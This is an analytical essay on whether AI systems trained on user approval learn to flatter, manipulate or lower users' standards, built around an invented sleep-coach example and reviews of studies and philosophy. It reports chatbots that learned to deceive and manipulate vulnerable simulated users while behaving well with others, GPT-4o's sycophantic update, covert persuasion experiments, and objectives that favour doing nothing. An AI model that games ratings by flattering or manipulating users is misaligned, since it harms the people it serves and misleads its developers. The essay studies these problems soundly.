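Influence may also be too weak to matter. Over ten days, reassurance beats honest coaching only if it raises the woman's later ratings above about 6.1. A longer period spreads the first day's loss over more days, but the threshold never falls below 6, because honest coaching gets a 6 every day. So however long she uses the coach, reassurance has to shift her standard by more than a point.

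A shift that large may be hard to achieve. In the Apple Watch experiment, low counts and training each shifted people's view of their activity by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. The scales differ, but if shifts of that size were typical, a coach would gain nothing by replacing honest advice with reassurance.

Even a weak influence on the woman's ratings can raise their total when the coach combines it with real help. If one day of reassurance added a lasting 0.4 points to her ratings, and the coach gave honest advice on the other nine days, the total would be 5 + 9 × 6.4 = 62.6, compared with 60 if the coach were honest every day. The gain is small, but a company could detect it by comparing the average ratings of many thousands of users.

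The threshold also depends on how much honest coaching helps. It is a full point in this example only because the woman values honest advice one point more than reassurance. For someone who sleeps badly because of a newborn baby or a night shift, advice might add only 0.2 points, and a shift of 0.4 would then be enough for reassurance to score higher. The incentive to change a user's standards is therefore likely to be strongest when coaching can do little to help.

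## What has been observed in recommender systems and chatbots

The sleep coach in the ten-day example is invented, but companies train real systems on their users' approval. Researchers have studied whether this training makes systems more pleasing or manipulative, and whether such behaviour changes how people judge things, but they have mostly studied these two questions separately, in different systems and with different people. Much of the evidence also fits the simpler explanation that people like flattery and rate it highly without changing their standards.

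### A question under the video

Most video apps choose what to show by predicting clicks and watch time. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, also asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen, and they can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe how the company trains its ranking system on the answers. They regard clicks and watch time as noisy proxies for satisfaction, and call users' own evaluations "the most direct and faithful expression of satisfaction".

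The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video. Fewer than 2% of these questions get a click, so the company receives an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. The engineers gave the answers their own part of the model, because the far more plentiful clicks would otherwise have swamped them. Training then compares a video the user preferred, x⁺, with one she liked less, x⁻:

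P(x⁺ preferred to x⁻) = σ(r(u, x⁺) − r(u, x⁻))

Here r(u, x) is the score the model gives video x for user u, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to make users' actual preferences more probable. The formula has no term for how watching a video changes the user's idea of a good video. But the system keeps updating on new answers from people who have been watching the videos it chose.

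Li and colleagues compared the questionnaire answers with behaviour and found that people engaged more with videos they said they were satisfied with than with the average video. This shows that the answers aren't random, but it tests them against the same behaviour that the questionnaire was supposed to improve on. Satisfaction measures also rose in A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product. The videos could have improved, or viewers could have come to expect less. Better videos seem more likely, because each answer rewards only the video the viewer has just watched, which leaves little time to change anyone's standards.

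### An update that users liked

A chatbot has more ways to please a user than a recommender that can only choose among existing videos. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

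An AI system is sycophantic when it agrees with or praises a user without justification. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, distinguish sycophancy from emotional support. A chatbot can comfort a man who fears that his colleagues are plotting against him without agreeing that they are. He may like both replies, and Anderson and colleagues argue that a model trained on approval learns to conflate sycophancy with support.

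OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. But it also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its early assessment doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

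User approval, already used as a reward in training, also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The release decision resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which kept whichever agents scored best.

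This is good evidence that user approval can push a commercial chatbot towards sycophancy, but it isn't evidence that users' standards changed. The update was fully available for only about three days, and the A/B testers could have liked it simply because people enjoy agreement. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but if flattery changes what they want, a longer horizon could make the problem worse, as in Carroll and colleagues' model.

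### Simulated users and deployed models

Simulations had already shown that training could produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and three co-authors tested recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they were shown. Recommenders that optimised long-term engagement had an incentive to shift users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Penalising unwanted shifts could prevent this while keeping some of the engagement.

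Two years later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, and the chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive some of them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the chatbots learned to pick them out and behaved well with everyone else. A company that looked at average ratings or a few sample conversations could easily miss this. The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiments show what chatbots can learn from this kind of training but don't show how real people react.

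In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 leading models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, respond to people who ask for advice. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. Among replies that took a clear position, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of dishonest or harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

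The human approval rate for the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers selected them, so 51% overstates the gap for ordinary disputes. Newer models have since replaced those tested. The results also don't show where the sycophancy came from. Ratings by users or paid raters are a plausible source, but the models could also have learned some of it from polite, supportive writing in their training text.

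### One agreeable conversation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how sycophancy affects the people who receive it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which most people would have blamed them, then read an AI-written reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the groups with the sycophantic AI scored on seven-point scales.

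| Outcome | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, presumably because they knew more about them and already had an opinion. The effects were still substantial for a single conversation. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had talked to the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the sycophantic one.

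Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that approved of the user's actions with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. They didn't include a neutral AI because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Whether the experiments demonstrate an influence incentive depends on how the flattering reply compares with no reply. The flattering reply got better ratings, and people who received it judged themselves more favourably than people who received criticism. But they might have judged themselves just as favourably without any reply. If so, the critical AI changed people's views of themselves, and the flattering AI got higher ratings for leaving those views unchanged.

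It is also unclear whether anyone's standards changed. Suppose a man shouted at his sister for arriving late. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, he might change his belief about what happened and think she was late on purpose, or he might change his standard and decide that shouting at someone for lateness is acceptable. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, so an incomplete picture of the conflict could explain the result. The researchers could have tested for a change of standard by asking participants to judge a stranger who had done the same thing, as in the vignette method.

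People's ratings of advice don't reliably show how much it influences them. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. People gave lower ratings to replies they thought came from an AI, but the replies' effect on their judgment did not differ significantly. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 600 people had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. They preferred an AI's advice to another person's, but neither changed how much they gave.

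People also don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. A sycophantic chatbot might still persuade people with bad reasons, because they tend to examine reasons less closely when they like the conclusion.

### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation can't show whether standards shift with repeated use. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Some talked every other day to a sycophantic AI about subjects such as relationships, careers and habits. Others talked to a neutral AI that offered several perspectives, or to one that challenged their views, and a fourth group had no AI.

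At the end of the study, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally well understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI can raise the standard by which people judge their relationships.

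This study has the best evidence of a changed standard among the studies of AI systems here. A woman who can get instant sympathy from a chatbot may start to find her husband's answers disappointing, even if he listens as well as he always did. Consistent with this, people who used the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by an average of 0.56 points. The gap was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic AI, and a statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to the lower satisfaction.

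Her conversations with her husband may actually have got worse. In another of the paper's experiments, with 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with a sycophantic AI felt less need to talk about it further (d = 0.26) and expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18). If she stops telling her husband about her worries, their conversations may become duller even if they spend as much time talking. Ibrahim and colleagues measured time and feelings, but not what people talked about.

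The AI might also have turned people against their friends and families by taking the user's side in arguments. The researchers tested this with a separate group of 1,099 people and found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person more, though three weeks of such conversations might. The difference in satisfaction was also small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory.

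In the ten-day example, the user lowers her standard for the coaching and rates it more highly. Here people seem to have raised their standard for other people, which could help the AI's maker only indirectly, by making the AI more attractive in comparison. Participants with the sycophantic AI did become nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. Over the three weeks they also felt increasingly understood by it, as did people with the neutral AI to a lesser extent, but other ratings of the AI stayed flat or fell slightly. If using the AI had led people to expect less of it, their ratings of its helpfulness should have risen too.

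When 500 people tried all three styles of AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Because the conversations were short, the choice shows that much of the sycophantic AI's appeal came from an existing taste for agreement. A company that let users choose would end up with many sycophantic chatbots even if the chatbots didn't change anyone's preferences.

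The AI in these experiments was sycophantic because the researchers had instructed it to be, not because it had learned from ratings. It also had no memory of earlier conversations. People who use chatbots as companions often choose a character and keep it for months, with a record of what they have told it. A three-week study of assigned advisers may underestimate the effects on these users, or overestimate them if the novelty wears off.

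### Advice that people follow

A chatbot can influence what people do as well as how they judge themselves. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed its advice about hobbies.

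The advice didn't improve people's wellbeing more than a chat about gardening or football. At the follow-up, the two groups had almost the same combined score from ten wellbeing questionnaires. People who said they had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues warn that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. People who have made an effort may also want to believe it was worthwhile.

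The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. Wellbeing rose after the hobby conversations but returned to about its starting level by the follow-up. Participants also self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said yes because it seemed like the right answer.

These results give no sign that people changed their standards, but they illustrate how a short-term satisfaction signal could mislead a developer. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. A chatbot rewarded for users' moods at that moment would therefore score higher by steering them away from their problems. By the follow-up the difference had disappeared, so users would have missed a possibly useful conversation in exchange for a brief improvement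 in mood.

GPT-4o's flattery may have made its advice more persuasive. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Luettgau and colleagues found that people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. Their broader measure of sycophancy showed no clear relationship with following advice. The link with flattery may also arise because some people both invite flattery and take advice readily.

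### More satisfied with the same amount of exercise

The case closest to the sleep coach is Bloom, an iPhone app for people who want to exercise more. Its chatbot, a cartoon bee called Beebo, helps users plan their week and asks how their workouts felt. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave the full app to 26 people for four weeks. Another 28 had a version with the same goals, reminders and animated garden, but no AI.

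| Average change over four weeks | With the AI coach | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with activity level (five-point scale) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Belief that their activity is good for their health (five-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with physical health | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Self-reported activity (MET-minutes) | +334 | +345 |

MET-minutes are minutes of activity weighted by how strenuous it is, and 334 of them correspond to roughly 100 minutes of walking. People with the AI coach became more satisfied with their activity than people without it, although both groups reported about the same increase in activity. The participants' Apple Watches recorded more daily steps than before in both groups, but the increase was about 690 steps a day smaller with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

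This is the pattern to expect if a coach lowers its users' standards or changes what they count as exercise. Some participants described something like the second. One, who had at first thought she didn't do enough, said the app helped her see digging holes in the garden as exercise. Organisational researchers would call this gamma change, because "active" now means something different to her. It also resembles the effect of the training in the Apple Watch experiment, which raised people's view of their activity without making them walk more.

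The evidence is weak. Jörke and colleagues didn't test the survey results for statistical significance, because they had many measures and few firm predictions. If we assume that individual changes in satisfaction had a standard deviation of one point, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.4 points or more between groups of this size about one time in seven. People who had spent four weeks with a friendly bee may also have wanted to give encouraging answers, though they didn't praise everything. Their ratings of how easy the app was to use fell by 11.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.7 in the other group.

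A more favourable reading is that a person who has always disliked exercise may judge herself too harshly, and a kinder standard could help her keep going. Weekly step counts held up slightly better over the four weeks with the AI, which weakly supports this reading, but again chance could explain the difference. One participant said instead that the AI "kind of was talking me out of doing the work".

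Jörke and colleagues built Beebo on a counselling method that avoids telling people what to do, and didn't train it to increase satisfaction. If the difference is real, it came from an ordinary attempt to be supportive. A company that compared the two versions by user satisfaction would choose the one with the AI, and would need to check the step counts to see that the AI hadn't made people more active.

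### Conversations that got a thumbs-up

The experiments so far used systems that researchers had set up, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use and rate Claude, a commercial chatbot. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An automated tool searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

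The three categories partly match the distinction between changed beliefs and changed standards. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by leading her to think the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment against her own values, which is closer to a changed standard. Or it could distort her actions by writing a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her views.

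Severe cases of any kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a typical case involving value judgments, a user repeatedly asked whether she was in the wrong, and Claude told her that her partner was "toxic" or that she should leave. Users usually asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. The search found no clear case in the main sample of a person whose values had changed, but it could have found one only if the user had recognised the change and mentioned it in the same conversation. People whose standards shift may never notice.

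Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. So were conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But the thumbs-up rate was well below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually become distorted, because those signs often included regret. For example, some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and then complained that "it wasn't me".

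Users seem to have given lower ratings when the chatbot influenced them mainly if they noticed the influence. But a liking for flattery could explain the high ratings just as well, since many of the flagged conversations contained emphatic agreement. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

The paper comes closer than the other studies to observing the whole loop, because it also tests whether the preference would survive training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, which stands in for human raters in standard chatbot training, to choose the best reply from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen barely changed as the sets grew, which suggests that the preference model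 did not favour them.

That preference model rewarded honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' taste for such replies. It didn't correct the problem either, since it didn't consistently select careful replies when they were available. The result may not apply to a company that trains directly on thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI partly did in April 2025.

Among the rated conversations, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could explain the rise if each new model learned from the approval of users whom the previous model had influenced. But Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't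 see whether a user's ratings rose over months as her judgment shifted.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how easily a chatbot can change people's minds without their noticing, by deliberately trying to do it. The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and image features, and 3,160 registered voters used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' opinions on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only in passing, when a conversation touched on a related topic, such as jobs or personal finances.

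Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from no effect. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion grew over time.

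The main obstacle was that users seldom discussed topics that let the chatbot bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. If the persuasion had no effect on those people, its average effect on the rest was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so brief asides seem to be much less persuasive than a direct argument. The comparison may overstate the difference, however, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while some users had seen their last aside weeks before being measured.

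The result counts against the idea that a general-purpose chatbot can easily change its users' opinions through small, scattered hints. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have firm views, and tested their instructions on real conversations to make the persuasion as effective as possible. A system trained on ratings would have to find its own method, and would get little reward for an effect this small.

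The experiment also shows why rising ratings don't prove that users' standards have changed. During the first four weeks, before the hidden persuasion began, users' average rating of the platform rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5, and their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42. They may just have learned what the platform was good for.

A coach is better placed to change a user's mind than this chatbot was, because the user opens the app to discuss the subject in question. Velez and colleagues tested something closer to coaching during the first four weeks. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them an unduly positive view and others a balanced one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of asides, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. People who ask a chatbot whether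 they were wrong to shout at a sister, or whether six hours of sleep is enough, also bring up the subject themselves. But they have evidence about their own lives that doesn't come from the chatbot, such as how tired they feel each morning after six hours of sleep.

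## Which of a user's judgments an AI system should serve

After ten days of reassurance, the woman in the sleep-coach example sincerely rates each day an 8. She sleeps no better than before, but she no longer expects to. When she installed the coach, she would have rated the same kind of day a 5, and she would have been dismayed to learn how soon she would settle for it.

A developer who wants the coach to serve the user has to choose between her two judgments. Better measurement wouldn't settle the choice, because the ratings would disagree even if the developer knew exactly what she thought on both dates. Coming first doesn't make the earlier judgment the right one. She may have picked up her original standard from a watch that labelled ordinary nights "Low", in which case the coach has only undone the watch's effect.

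### Past wishes and present ones

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit asks whether people have any reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. A man who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants this only if he still feels like swimming by then. A young man who wants above all to be a poet may want this even if he later stops caring about poetry. Yet if he loses interest by middle age, few people would think he should write poems for the sake of his younger self. Parfit thinks ignoring an old desire is especially reasonable if the desire rested on a value judgment the person has since rejected.

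By this reasoning, the coach should serve the woman as she is now. But Parfit's argument concerns people who have changed their minds, and the woman learned nothing new about sleep and weighed no reasons; she read the same soothing message until it seemed true.

Another of Parfit's examples favours the earlier self. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals plans to give the peasants the land he expects to inherit. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel bound by her promise, because only the young man could have released her from it.

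In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice makes a similar arrangement when she tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food, the assistant has clear evidence that her earlier self foresaw the request and objected to it. The woman with the sleep coach left no such instruction. She wanted help and didn't foresee that she might stop wanting it.

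### Wanting less because less is available

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster took the title of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, yet judged by his wishes, keeping them from him does him no harm. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. He uses the term only when the change happens without the person noticing, as a way of reducing frustration. This excludes deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did, and manipulation by someone else.

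The sleep coach falls between these categories. Nobody set out to manipulate the woman, but the coach's messages had much the same effect on her as frustration has in the fable. They comforted her but didn't help her, and giving up on better sleep was the easiest response.

Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from those that people learn from experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and come to prefer the city will usually keep that preference, but an adaptive preference tends to disappear when the missing option returns. A developer could test for this by giving the woman two weeks of honest advice. If she slept better and said she had forgotten what it was like to feel rested, her contentment probably depended on having no alternative. But the advice might also have raised her standard, so the test can't prove that her earlier contentment was a mistake.

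The economist Amartya Sen uses examples from India to argue that contentment is a poor measure of how people are doing. In a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the great Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen thought the widows had learned not to expect much, not that they were healthier. In a later article he compared Indian states and found that people in Kerala, where people lived longest, reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives were much shorter, reported the least. A government that judged health policy by these answers would have rated Bihar's above Kerala's.

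In *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who worked with Sen, describes a change in the other direction. She met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had not thought of their condition as unhealthy until a government programme taught them that it was. Afterwards they were much more discontented, so an AI system rewarded for their satisfaction would have learned not to teach them this.

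Mediocre sleep is a far smaller harm than malnutrition. Sen and Nussbaum could also compare what people said with how long those people lived and whether they had enough to eat. The developer of a sleep coach has less evidence to check a user's rating against, and so should be less confident in calling the user's contentment mistaken.

### Whether she can be wrong about her own wellbeing

How far contentment can mislead depends on what wellbeing is. Parfit sorts theories of wellbeing into three groups:

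- Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in how good life feels. If reassurance has made the woman's mornings pleasanter, she is better off. She could misremember how pleasant they were, or not know that better sleep would have made them pleasanter still.
- Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. She can be wrong about whether she is getting it. Some of these theorists count only the desires she would have if she were fully informed, which gives her more ways to be wrong.
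- Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. In their view, she could be satisfied and well informed and still be wrong about how well she is doing.

An objective-list theorist would therefore look mainly at whether her sleep has changed, while a hedonist could count a lower standard as a benefit in itself.

One of Parfit's examples challenges the simplest desire theory, in which wellbeing is the sum of a person's satisfied desires. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and he promises you a lifetime's supply. Accepting would add thousands of satisfied desires to your life, but hardly anyone thinks it would make your life better. Parfit suggests that desire theorists should look instead at people's preferences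 about their lives as a whole. Real-time reward adds up ratings as they come in, so it is open to the same objection.

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, the philosopher L. W. Sumner proposes a compromise in which a person's satisfaction with her life counts as long as it is informed and autonomous. The woman's satisfaction probably fails this test, since she doesn't know that the coach reassures her only because this raises the ratings she gives.

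The main objection to this is that somebody would have to decide that her contentment doesn't count, and here that would be a company. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel her to do anything. In a 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner argues that many are rational and that people can reasonably act on those they endorse on reflection. Nussbaum doesn't want to force anyone either. She wants governments to make sure people can eat, while leaving them free to fast.

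This objection is stronger against some responses than others. A coach that mentions the effects of evening coffee isn't compelling anyone, but it would be harder to defend if it kept mentioning them after she asked it to stop. Once the coach has lowered her standard, however, leaving it alone isn't neutral, because she never agreed to the change.

### Eight objectives for one coach

Carroll and colleagues treat the question as a choice among objectives for the system. They compare eight, including real-time, final and initial reward, and find that each can either lead to unwanted influence or make a system too cautious to be useful.

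The ten-day example shows how the objectives differ. As before, the woman would rate a day of honest advice 6 and a day of reassurance 5 by her original standard. One day of reassurance permanently lowers that standard, which adds 3 points to every rating. The coach can now also send no message, which she would rate 5.5 by her original standard and 8.5 by the lowered one. In a second version of the example, the lowered standard also makes advice irritating, so she rates it 7 instead of 9. Without the coach, her standard would stay the same. The table shows the best plan under each objective.

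| Objective | Judgment that scores each day | If advice stays welcome | If advice would become irritating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers on that day | Reassure once, then advise | Reassure once, then send nothing |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Reassure once, advise on other days | Reassure once, send nothing on other days |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Advise | Advise |
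| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had without the coach | Advise | Advise |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers on that day, which the coach must not change | Advise | Advise |
| Myopic reward | Hers on that day, ignoring later days | Advise | Advise |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks | Advise | Advise or send nothing, depending on the pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every one she could come to have | Advise | Send nothing |

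Initial reward works well here only because she started with a demanding standard. If another app had already lowered her standard, using initial reward would preserve the lower standard. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is.

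Natural shifts reward tries to avoid this by allowing for the ways people change on their own. It scores each day by the judgments the user might have had if the system had never acted, weighted by their probability:

natural shifts reward = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ without the system) × R(x_t; θ)

But people can also change for the worse on their own. Suppose the woman had a probability p of resigning herself to poor sleep without any coach. In the second version of the example, a day of advice scores 6(1 − p) + 7p, and a day without a message scores 5.5(1 − p) + 8.5p. Advice scores higher only if p is below 0.25. The coach would therefore stop advising the people most likely to give up, who may need advice most.

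Natural shifts reward does not always prevent the system from changing people either. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet into a man called Derek. His greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never pursues it. An assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he hates it and values each further step at −10. Because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, both initial reward and natural shifts reward favour making him a poet and keeping him one.

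Constrained real-time reward rules out such changes. The system may choose only plans under which the user's state of mind develops as it would have without the system, and it picks the one with the highest real-time reward. In the table, advice is allowed because the example assumes it doesn't affect her standard. But in Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's state of mind includes her beliefs, so a coach that taught her something about caffeine would break the rule. In most of their examples, the only plan this objective favours is to do nothing.

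With myopic reward, the coach is rewarded for one step at a time, so it gains nothing by lowering her standard today to raise tomorrow's rating. It can still raise today's rating by flattering her, and it will be worse at tasks that require planning. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is really short-sighted, because an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments can select for longer-term influence.

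Privileged reward scores everything by a single judgment that the designer considers correct, such as the one the woman would make if she were well rested and fully informed. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the designer chooses the judgment well, but how to choose it was the original problem. This approach is also the most directly open to the charge of paternalism.

### A veto for every possible self

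Unambiguous desirability is an attempt to avoid picking. A plan passes if every judgment the user could come to have favours it over inaction, or is at least indifferent:

value of the plan by θ ≥ value of doing nothing by θ, for every reachable θ

Doing nothing always passes the first condition, so Carroll and colleagues add a second. Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one that can't be made better according to one of the user's judgments without becoming worse according to another. A ban on influence would stop a tutor or therapy chatbot from changing people, but this rule allows it if no version of them would object.

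The rule works well when advice stays welcome. Over ten days, advice scores 60 and silence 55 by the original standard, and 90 and 85 by the lowered one. If the lowered standard makes advice irritating, advice still wins by the original standard but loses by the lowered one, 70 to 85, so it fails the rule. Reassurance loses to silence by both standards, and no mixture of advice and reassurance passes, so the coach can only stay silent.

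The woman still has her original standard and wants help. But because the coach could have reassured her into lowering that standard, the rule lets a version of her that doesn't exist veto the advice. A system with more ways to change people has to satisfy more of these possible selves, so the rule allows a more persuasive system to do less.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful action passes their test, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. This seems right for Bob, whom the system can only leave alone or turn into a conspiracy theorist, but too strict for a coach whose user is asking for advice.

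Carroll and colleagues also point out that the right answer can differ even when the ratings are the same. A man who is afraid of water might value his first swimming lesson at −100 and later ones at 100, just as Bob does with the conspiracy theories, yet many people would think a friend was right to encourage him. A formula that contains only ratings can't distinguish the two cases. They conclude that designers must either accept a good deal of inaction or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other through changes of mind without a formula.

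### Ratings that arrive late

Some practical proposals are meant to improve the ratings themselves. Anderson and colleagues argue in *Position* that, days or weeks after a conversation, developers should ask willing users how things turned out. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after validating them. In one of the paper's examples, a user repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may not be wrong on any one occasion. But after weeks of such replies, the user may have put off looking honestly at the situation, and asking later about regret could reveal this.

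Whether delaying the rating helps depends on how long the influence lasts. Suppose honest advice is worth 1 point more to a user than reassurance by a fixed standard, but reassurance adds 3 points to her rating, and this effect halves every week. After one week, reassurance still adds 1.5 points, so she rates it higher than honest advice. After two weeks, it adds 0.75, so she rates honest advice higher. If the effect is permanent, as in the ten-day example, no delay is long enough.

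Someone who keeps using the coach while the company waits for her rating also gets more reassurance, which can affect that rating. Delayed ratings therefore work better for a single decision, such as whether to quit a job, than for a coach that people consult every day. They should also reduce the influence of passing moods, which briefly made discussing a personal problem look worse in Luettgau and colleagues' study.

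A delayed rating is a form of final reward, which ignores the user's earlier judgments. The usual argument for it, that people judge better in hindsight, is much weaker when the system being rated has influenced how they judge.

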